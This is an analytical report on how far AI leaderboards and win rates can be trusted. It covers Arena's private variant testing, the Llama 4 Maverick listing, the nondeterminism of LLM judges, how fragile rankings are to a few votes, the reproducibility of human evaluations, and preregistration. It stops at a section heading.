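Investors have put far more money into Arena than it earns in a year. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* announced in January 2026 a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

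When it became a company, LMArena promised to remain neutral and to put community trust ahead of revenue. It also says that the public's votes decide the ranking and that it treats every model the same way. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) argues that businesses value Arena because it is separate from the companies it ranks, so selling a top place would destroy what its customers pay for. In its October funding announcement, quoted by IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use.

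These arguments make it unlikely that Arena would sell a rank outright. They give less assurance against rules that help frequent customers without changing anyone's votes, such as rules on how many unreleased versions a company can test or how much conversation data it receives. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when developers test more, and has a reason to keep testing easy. It publishes its ranking code but only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the method more fully than the results.

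The other arenas have financial ties too. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, according to OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, and Scale AI's Showdown ranks Meta's models. compar:IA at first relied on free computing credits from partners including Google and Microsoft, but now pays for access to the models.

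## What can developers still choose inside a crowd arena?

On Arena, a developer can't choose the voters, the opponents or the scoring rule, but it can still choose the model. Shortly before a launch, a company often has several candidate versions that differ in training data, tone or length. It can enter them all as private variants, under anonymous labels, and release whichever scores best. Advertising that version's rank without mentioning the others is selective disclosure, because readers can't tell how many versions it was chosen from.

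The fullest study of the practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for which Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for the AI company Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. The authors disclose this and say they began investigating Arena after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles. Arena also had a stake, since its ranking is of little use if people don't trust it. Readers can check much of the arithmetic on both sides.

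### How many variants companies tested

Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues gathered their own sample. From January to March 2025 they ran a program that opened about 150 battles a day and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. It recorded 5,864 battles. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the ranking.

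"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 private model variants on Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4, while Google had ten and Amazon seven. The start-up Reka had one, and universities had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

These counts are approximate. Models can be wrong about who made them (some of Arena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT), and Singh and colleagues attributed a few variants to Meta based on only one or two replies. They could not identify the developers of another 14 private models. The audit also took place just before a Meta launch, so Meta may not have stood out as much over a whole year. But Arena did not dispute the number in its point-by-point reply.

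Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. An experimental Gemini model reached first place on 14 November 2024, a version of ChatGPT displaced it on the 20th, and a newer experimental Gemini took first place the next day. They think a company could hardly produce two leaders in a week unless it was testing several models in parallel. That is plausible, although the two Gemini versions could also have been successive stages of one project.

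Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about whether every company had the same opportunity to test models privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large labs enter more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before they began their experiments, so this number is weak evidence of normal use.

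In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants. The earlier text was evidently unclear about this, and a company that didn't know about the option couldn't use it.

### How much luck can add

The sharpest disagreement is about how much private testing can raise a score. Arena quotes the original paper as claiming that it could add more than 100 points. In their May 2025 revision, Singh and colleagues give about 50 points for 20 variants, although they still give about 100 points for ten in a summary box. The abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives no figure, so 50 points is the better-supported estimate.

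Both figures come from a simulation that draws the variants' true scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, generates battles for each variant, and records the highest score. Arena objected that the width of the curve was arbitrary, and that a wider curve automatically produces a higher maximum. Arena estimated the real gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

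The part of the gain that comes from luck doesn't depend on that choice. For a model facing equally strong opponents, the standard error of its rating after $n$ votes is

$$\sigma = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At 3,000 votes, the standard error of a variant's score is 6.3 Elo points. The highest of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25 on average (the factor $c_k$ from the opening section), so the luckiest of 50 identical variants gains about 14 points. Arena's estimate of 11 points is slightly lower. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 because it replaces $c_k$ with the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which is too high when $k$ is as small as 50.

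All three figures are far below 50. A lead of 14 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, but it can be worth several places on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's top model had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place. That gap is 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so 14 points would be worth nearly five places.

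Arena is right that this advantage fades. If it pools the 3,000 test votes with 3,000 fresh ones, the 14-point overstatement falls to 7 points, and after 27,000 fresh votes to about 1.4. But a launch announcement comes out at the start, when the overstatement is largest.

### When the variants really differ

By the opening section's formula, a developer can gain 50 points from 20 variants only if their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling noise at 3,000 votes accounts for a standard deviation of only 6, so the rest must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

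The table compares identical variants with variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from Singh and colleagues. It assumes 3,000 votes per variant.

| Variants tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

With real differences of this size, about nine tenths of the gain would last, because Arena's voters do prefer the chosen variant. The rest is luck, which new votes would remove. Singh and colleagues count the lasting part as bias too, but it is a fair score for the chosen variant as long as the company releases that variant.

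A leaderboard that ranks its entries correctly can still mislead anyone who compares companies, because some companies test more variants than others. Suppose company A's variants average 1200 points and company B's average 1220, both with a standard deviation of 20. If A tests ten and publishes the best while B enters only one, A will score about 1232 on average and B 1220. The leaderboard correctly shows that A's entry is more popular, but B had the stronger set of models, and its own best of ten would have scored about 1252. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar reversal to show why unequal testing matters.

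Arena is in the best position to measure how much real variants differ. It could publish the standard deviation of each company's private scores without identifying the variants.

### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The team then compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which each did slightly better on different benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

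Arena objected that the paper had omitted the margins of error for the identical copies, and that the margins overlap. The revised paper includes the margins but keeps the lower score at 1052, which Arena gives as 1054. The margins are about 21 points either way, which corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes per copy. With that many votes, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so the copies' 17-point gap is unremarkable.

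The concern about ranks remains. A company that could choose which copy to publish would have gained four places from noise. Readers who look at the margins would know not to take those places seriously, but Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Arena did not allow ties in its ranks, and a company can quote its rank in a press release without the margin.

The two larger models' versions probably did differ in popularity, even though their margins overlap as well. The standard error of their 38-point difference is about 17 points, and two equally popular models would end up at least 38 points apart only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 3% suggests, because Singh and colleagues describe the two figures as the extremes of the scores obtained. One pair of versions also can't show how much a developer would typically gain.

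### Better, or better liked?

Arena argues that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. If one of ten variants explains things more clearly than the rest, users benefit when the company releases it.

Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that "best" is ambiguous. The final candidates often have different strengths but similar overall quality, so a clear lead on Arena can tip the decision towards the one its voters prefer. That variant may be clearer, but it may also be chattier or more flattering, and each of these qualities raises an Arena score in the same way.

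A developer choosing among 27 variants can check their factual accuracy, or show their answers to its own customers, and publish those results next to the Arena score. If the most popular variant is at least as accurate as the others, choosing it served users. If it is noticeably less accurate, the developer gained popularity but lost accuracy that users would probably want.

### Llama 4 Maverick

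When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its leaderboard entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for human preference. According to the NeurIPS abstract by Singh and colleagues, the developer with 27 private variants made one model public, and it ranked second. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that the experimental version wasn't the model Meta had released to the public. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank therefore got a model that the leaderboard's voters had not judged.

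Arena responded on 8 April, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. It released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so people could read the answers, said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to update its rules.

The ranked model's name included the word "Experimental", so Meta had not completely hidden the difference, and Arena did not accuse Meta in its statement of intending to deceive. Whatever Meta intended, the effect on readers was much the same. More votes wouldn't have helped, because they would have made the wrong model's score more precise.

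The episode differs from ordinary private testing, in which a company might try 27 versions and release the winner. The company can defend that choice, especially if it mentions the other 26. But if it releases a different version from the one that was scored, the score doesn't describe the product.

### Extra entries in public

Banning private tests wouldn't completely prevent developers from benefiting from luck. Hays and colleagues proved that a company can gain by publicly entering several copies of one model, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each copy collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance at a lucky score. The copies also compete with every other model, which can raise or lower the company's chances, but this effect is small with enough votes.

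A developer could enter exact copies of a model or several versions saved at different points in the same training run, each of which would look like a legitimate model. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in rank after their developer added one or a few copies.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the votes give the first copy 1210 points and the second 1224, both end up with 1210. If the scores are reversed, the first copy keeps its 1224. Either way, the company's top score is the same as if it had entered only the first copy.

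The method leaves a small advantage, which shrinks as the number of votes per pair grows. The method also depends on companies knowing roughly which of their models is better, though in the simulations it still improved the ranking's accuracy when they made some mistakes. It does nothing about a variant that voters truly prefer for its tone.

Dishonest participants can also distort a crowd arena by manipulating votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used public Arena data and found that manipulation could raise the rank of nearly every model they tested.

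### Who receives Arena's data

Each battle sends a user's prompt to two models, so a developer that enters more models sees more of what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of battles its models had appeared in.

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
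| 41 fully open-source models combined | 8.9% |

Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only open-source models, here meaning those with a permissive licence. Adding open-weight models, which people can download under a licence with some restrictions, gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Developers partly control how much data they get. Singh and colleagues found that the prompts Cohere collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one private variant to three. A company that runs its models on its own servers sees every prompt they receive. At the time, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles.

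Arena controls the rest, because it decides how often each model appears. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google each took part in 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues recorded, while models from Reka and the non-profit Allen AI never exceeded about 3%. Those peaks are rough because each comes from one day's sample, which for OpenAI was only 100 battles. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the policy still gives the most data to companies that already lead.

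Models stop producing data when Arena stops showing them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share was higher for open models (88% to 89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

Retiring a model can also distort the scores. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of prompts halfway through and withdrew one model at the same time. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed, because the withdrawn model's record reflected only the old prompts. They chose the win rates to make the problem visible, so the simulation doesn't show how much retirement has changed real rankings.

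### Does the data help a model win?

Training on last month's prompts helps most if next month's are similar. Among 197,217 single-message prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, Singh and colleagues found that about 20% duplicated another prompt from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Memorising old prompts would therefore help with only a small part of the next month's test. A company could gain more from learning which kinds of request are common and what sort of answer wins.

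To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The runs were equally long and differed only in how much of the data came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. The researchers compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

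| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 points, a relative gain of 112%, which is far too large to be luck with 500 prompts. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself.

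Arena is right about that. By the Elo formula, moving from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points, and Singh and colleagues offer no evidence that the fine-tuned model would gain close to that much with human voters. They justify their choice of test by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena, but that correlation describes how existing models rank on the two tests. A model trained on Arena data might have learned habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do, such as putting answers into lists, and these could raise its score much more on Arena-Hard than on Arena.

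Even so, the experiment makes some benefit on Arena likely, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena and its judge agrees with the voters to some extent. Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they didn't tune the training recipe and believe some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data. But a leading company's model already answers most Arena prompts well, so it has less to learn from them than a small model does. Entering the three copies on Arena would have measured the benefit directly.

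The MMLU scores fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. The lower scores do show that the model didn't become more knowledgeable, but MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the model may still have become more helpful to people who have never visited Arena. Comparing the three copies on requests from another service would be a better test of that.

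A company can also benefit from the conversations without training on them. If it sees that Arena's visitors are writing more prompts in Russian, as they did in 2024, it can add Russian text from other sources to its training data. This improves the product for Russian speakers and also raises the score, so whether it counts as gaming depends on whom the model is for.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena said it would openly state the rule on multiple variants, mark retired models, and label a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

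That threshold was lenient. Arena had been listing such models once they had 2,000 votes from the start of testing, and at that number the highest-scoring of ten identical variants gains about 12 points by chance. A company could have tested ten variants at a time and avoided the label. The April 2026 rules are stricter because they apply the preliminary label to any privately tested model. They also require written confirmation for an early listing, which directly addresses the Maverick problem.

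Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to permanently publish the score of every private variant and to limit how many each company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. It says it has always published results only for models that the public can use. Publishing every failed experiment would reveal a good deal about a company's unreleased work and might drive companies to test elsewhere.

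Singh and colleagues also want developers to disclose how many variants they tested, which would reveal much less. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants, each with 3,000 votes, could calculate that luck had added at most about 13 points to its score on average.

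## Can published win rates be reproduced?

An outsider can check a published win rate by running the same judge on the same answers again, recomputing the percentage from the released verdicts, or repeating the study with new prompts, judges or raters. Each check requires different material and catches different problems.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same setup | The prompts, both models' answers, the exact judge, its instructions and its settings | A result that varies from run to run |
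| Recompute from released data | Every verdict and the scoring code | Arithmetic errors, missing verdicts, a flattering tie rule, dependence on a few verdicts |
| Repeat with new prompts or judges | Access to both models, and a description of how the developer chose the prompts and judges | A result that holds only for the original choices |

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a successful reproduction. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a distinction between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. If a developer reports a 54% win rate and a repeat gives 52%, the repeat has not reproduced the value, but it has reproduced the finding that the new model wins. The conclusion that customers will prefer the new model could still be wrong.

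Public benchmarks come with most of the material needed to reproduce their win rates. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include their prompts, the baseline's answers and the judge's instructions. Arena and compar:IA release samples of their votes, from which anyone can compute a ranking.

Developers who test on hidden prompts publish much less information. Some release a sample of the prompts or the number of ties, while others release only a percentage. An outsider who has just the percentage can only design a new comparison and see whether it favors the same model.

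Even a fully documented setup can become impossible to rerun if its judge model is retired. The translated version of Arena-Hard originally used GPT-4o as its judge, and Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring that model.

### Ten reruns at temperature zero

For *Pinned and Still Unstable* (September 2026), Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, ran four LLM judges ten times each on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Ten candidate models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba answered each prompt only once, so any change in a verdict came from the judge. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, and their reported versions stayed the same throughout.

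The table shows each judge's test–retest disagreement, averaged over all pairs of runs. MT-Bench's judge grades answers one at a time, so its column shows how often the higher-scoring model in a pair changed between runs, including changes to or from a tie. That column covers only the opening questions, because the judges saw the follow-ups without the earlier conversation.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
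|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 14.7% |

Most verdicts stayed the same when comparisons were repeated. With Gemini, the study's main judge, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, and any two runs gave different verdicts on about 40% of those. This share was similar for every judge (34% to 40%), so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed. Yorke's repeats, on two closely matched models, gave rates of up to 21%.

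The changes mostly cancelled out. With Gemini as the judge, the winner, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Under every judge, any candidate that beat the baseline in one run beat it in every run.

The other judges' rankings varied more between runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five differed in at least 36% of pairs because two models were nearly tied for fifth place. The developer of either model could have advertised a top-five result by choosing which run to report.

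### Why more prompts help more than more reruns

Ayyagari also used the bootstrap to estimate which places in the ranking would stay the same with a different sample of prompts. This method draws prompts at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. It then picks one of the ten runs for each prompt and recalculates the scores. If the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stays ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 such draws, the benchmark can't reliably separate them.

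With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs failed this test on Arena-Hard and 4 of 9 on AlpacaEval. Ayyagari then averaged the ten runs for each prompt, which removes most of the judge's variation, and the counts stayed at 6 and 4. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would therefore have left about as many pairs unresolved, because the benchmarks have too few prompts to separate such similar models.

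The standard error of a win rate shows why reruns help so little. If $v_p$ is the variance between prompts, $v_r$ the variance between reruns of the same prompt, $R$ the number of reruns and $n$ the number of prompts,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{v_p + v_r/R}{n}}$$

Without ties, the variance between repeated verdicts on the same prompt, $v_r$, is half the test–retest disagreement rate, or about 0.025 for a judge that disagrees with itself 5% of the time. For two evenly matched models the total variance is 0.25, so the variance between prompts, $v_p$, is 0.225. With 500 prompts, judging each prompt ten times instead of once reduces the standard error of the win rate from 2.24 percentage points to 2.13. Judging 1,000 prompts once each reduces it to 1.58 points and requires a fifth as many verdicts as judging 500 prompts ten times.

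### Fifteen expected winners

Ayyagari next chose 15 pairs of models, each with an expected winner. Nine expectations came from the companies' own line-ups, where one model was, for example, larger or newer than another in the same family. Four came from public leaderboards and two were Ayyagari's own. None was a published result on these benchmarks, so the experiment can't show what share of published win rates would fail to reproduce.

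Twelve of the expected winners came out ahead in all ten of Gemini's runs. Only eight did so in every run of every judge that compared them. The other seven failed in different ways:

| Expected result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash beats Flash-Lite | Judges disagreed on the winner |
| Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1 | Judges disagreed on the winner |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Qwen3-235B | Only Gemini agreed |
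| Claude Opus 4.5 beats Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 failed to confirm it in 1 of 10 runs |
| Llama 4 Maverick beats Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini failed to confirm it in 4 of 10 runs |
| Qwen3-235B beats Qwen3-Next-80B | Every judge preferred the other model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 beats Qwen3-235B | Every judge preferred the other model |

Requiring every run to agree is a strict standard, and ten of the 15 expectations hold if a majority of each judge's runs is enough. The change in the order of the two Llama models is unsurprising, since their win rates against the baseline were 39.6% and 39.3%. The last result in the table depended on answer length. Claude's answers averaged 1,471 characters and Qwen's 2,577, and after a correction for length, the winner varied with the judge and the method.

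Gemini's preference for Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like self-preference, but truncated answers could also explain it. Ayyagari limited the candidates to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of their Arena-Hard answers, and some judges may penalise unfinished answers more than other judges do. Judges agreed less on Arena-Hard (Kendall's tau between pairs of judges ranged from 0.42 to 0.87) than on AlpacaEval (0.87 to 0.96), where the limit affected very few answers. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so only a rerun with complete answers would settle the question.

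The paper's first version gave the limit as 4,096 tokens, and Ayyagari corrected it in a revision. Anyone who followed the original description would have generated different answers. Ayyagari offers the verdicts and code on request and plans to release them publicly.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the token it calculates to be most probable. The calculation can vary slightly because computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

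A cloud provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the judge model adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the judge writes. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the judge's explanation and verdict can change too.

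Some models also send each token through only a few of their many components, called experts, and other customers' requests can affect which experts are used. Providers may run the same request on different hardware each time. Ayyagari took these explanations from earlier work and didn't test them.

If the platform sometimes returned a saved verdict instead of running the judge again, the true disagreement rates are higher than those in the table. Saved verdicts could also explain part of Haiku's apparent consistency.

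### How much can a few votes change?

When votes are released, an auditor can check whether a ranking depends on a handful of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two Arena votes was enough to change the leader. They applied the same test to several other datasets.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the most influential votes, and fit the Bradley–Terry model again. The second fit confirms that the order changes, but the search can miss other small sets that would change it.

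| Dataset | Judge | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena for web development | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

A small number in this table mainly means that the top two are close. It doesn't mean that the removed votes were mistaken or that anyone manipulated them. The basketball scores were presumably correct, yet 17 games out of 109,892 decided which team ranked first.

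Some votes also have more influence than others. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a loss to a much weaker opponent lowers a model's estimated strength more than a loss to an equal one, because the loss to the weaker opponent was very unlikely under the fit. The two decisive Arena votes were losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

This kind of fragility is different from statistical uncertainty, and a win rate can have either without the other. Suppose a model wins 270 of 500 comparisons and loses 230. Reversing the result would require removing 41 wins, or about 8% of the data, but the 95% interval for the win rate still includes 50%. If a model instead wins 50,500 of 100,000 comparisons and loses the rest, removing 1,001 wins, or about 1% of the data, reverses the result, although two equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time.

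Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. Arena's leader stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials, and every other dataset's leader did so in all 100. So Arena's first place was uncertain even without a deliberate search for influential votes. Ranking models by their confidence intervals, as Arena has also done, made the ranking somewhat more stable, but removing 29 well-chosen votes still changed which models shared first place.

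Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it has carefully written questions and expert raters. It also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain some of the difference.

### What happened when researchers repeated human evaluations

Researchers had trouble reproducing human judgements of language systems before chat models became widespread. The ReproHum project planned for several laboratories to repeat published human evaluations of systems that generated text, including summaries and paraphrases. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that most of the candidate evaluations were dropped before anyone could repeat them.

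The project found 116 suitable papers published between 2018 and 2022. Fewer than 5% had enough public information for another team to repeat the evaluation, and about half didn't report how many people took part. The project emailed each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Many of them no longer had the files, often because they had left the university where they did the work.

In the end, only 20 papers came with enough information for closer study. The project chose six experiments from them and found flaws in five. Repeating those five exactly would have repeated their flaws, so the project decided to correct and standardise each experiment before having two laboratories run it.

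The later results were more encouraging. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) bring together 26 sets of original and repeated evaluations in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They measure how much the scores varied as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. By their rough thresholds, reproducibility was good for eight sets (variation below about 10%), middling for 13 and poor for five (above about 30%).

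Comparisons between systems reproduced better than direct ratings, with an average variation of 16% compared with 23%. Reproducibility also tended to be better in experiments with more raters and simple answer options. Both findings favour pairwise win rates, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

One of the 2025 experiments closely resembled a win-rate comparison. Raters saw summaries from two systems, MemSum and NeuSum, and ranked the better one first. The table gives each system's average rank, where lower is better.

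| Study | MemSum | NeuSum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 | MemSum |
| First repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 | MemSum |
| Second repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 | NeuSum |

The second repeat doesn't prove the original result wrong. The experiment had fewer than 70 items and only a few raters, and the gap was small in both repeats. According to Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), identical experiments can give different results because of poor practice or because of the particular items or raters sampled. They recommend running several comparable experiments.

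*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an earlier study in which raters ranked three explanations of fact-checking decisions for 40 inputs. The new scores differed slightly from the original ones but supported the same main conclusions.

### Software that records the whole comparison

Much of the information that ReproHum couldn't obtain is easy for software to save automatically. JudgeArena, an open-source tool that Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, its multilingual version and MT-Bench through one program. The user picks the benchmark, the two models and the judge, and can set the answer order and length limits. Each run produces a folder with all the verdicts and a record of:

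- the exact command and every setting, including defaults the user didn't change
- the software versions and the version of JudgeArena's own code
- hashes of the judge's instructions and of the list of selected prompts
- any answers that the program cut short, and the number of tokens used

An auditor with these records can quickly find out why two runs differ. A record would also have contained the correct token limit for Ayyagari's candidates.

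The records also help readers recompute win rates. One example in the paper lists 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts, with a win rate of 14.3%. That equals (3 + 1)/28, so a reader can tell that the program counted each tie as half a win and left out the missing verdicts.

JudgeArena uses an open judge by default, which an auditor can download and keep using even if its maker withdraws it. On a sample of Arena votes, the open model Gemma 4 31B agreed with voters about as often as the best closed model tested, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 for both. If the answers already exist, an auditor could repeat a 500-prompt comparison in both orders with 1,000 verdicts, which cost 25 cents with Gemma and 47 cents with the closed model.

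Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that JudgeArena can't guarantee identical output, because graphics chips don't always calculate in the same order and companies can change the models they host. Scores from different versions of JudgeArena may not be comparable. JudgeArena's scores also differ from the benchmarks' official scores, because by default its judge grades both answers out of ten instead of naming a winner.

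### Comparisons that were never reported

All these checks start from a result that someone chose to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten comparisons with JudgeArena, releases the folder with the most favourable result and deletes the other nine. An auditor can confirm the settings, recompute the win rate and rerun the judge with much the same result, but nothing in the released folder shows that the other nine existed.

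Repeating the study with new prompts can show that the original win rate was too high, but not why. If a developer reported the best of ten 500-prompt comparisons between equally good models, a new comparison would come out 3.4 points lower on average. The difference between two separate 500-prompt results has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a drop of that size could easily be luck. With thousands of new prompts, an auditor could be more confident that the original figure was too high, but still couldn't tell whether the developer had picked the best of several comparisons or had run only one and got lucky.

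Released votes have the same limitation, because they leave out Arena's private variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* could at least look for those variants on the live site, but outsiders cannot do this when a developer runs the comparison on its own computers.

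## Would preregistration stop developers from picking the result?

Audits can't reveal comparisons that a developer never reported. In preregistration, researchers instead write down their question, design and analysis before they see any results, and post the plan on a site that time-stamps it, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. Readers can then compare the plan with the published study and see which decisions the researchers made before seeing the results.

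Researchers can depart from a preregistered plan, for example by replacing a judge model that becomes unavailable partway through, if they report the change and the reason. They can also add unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory. But they can no longer present a choice they made after seeing the results as part of the original plan.

### Registered reports and the evidence from psychology

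Researchers who preregister a study can still choose not to publish it if the results are disappointing. A registered report addresses this problem because a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports. A plausible reason is that publication of registered reports depends less on the results, although researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses.

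The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples (960 participants on average, compared with 537), but the two groups did not clearly differ in effect size or in how often results were significant.

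Preregistration may not stop developers from picking the result, partly because authors often depart from their plans without mentioning it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every deviation, and the other 24 left at least one deviation partly or wholly undisclosed. Most undisclosed changes concerned the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data. In a win-rate study, those rules would include the one for removing garbled prompts.

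Some plans are also too vague to restrict anyone. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found that plans often lacked methodological details and that longer templates usually led to more complete plans.

### Proposals for language technology

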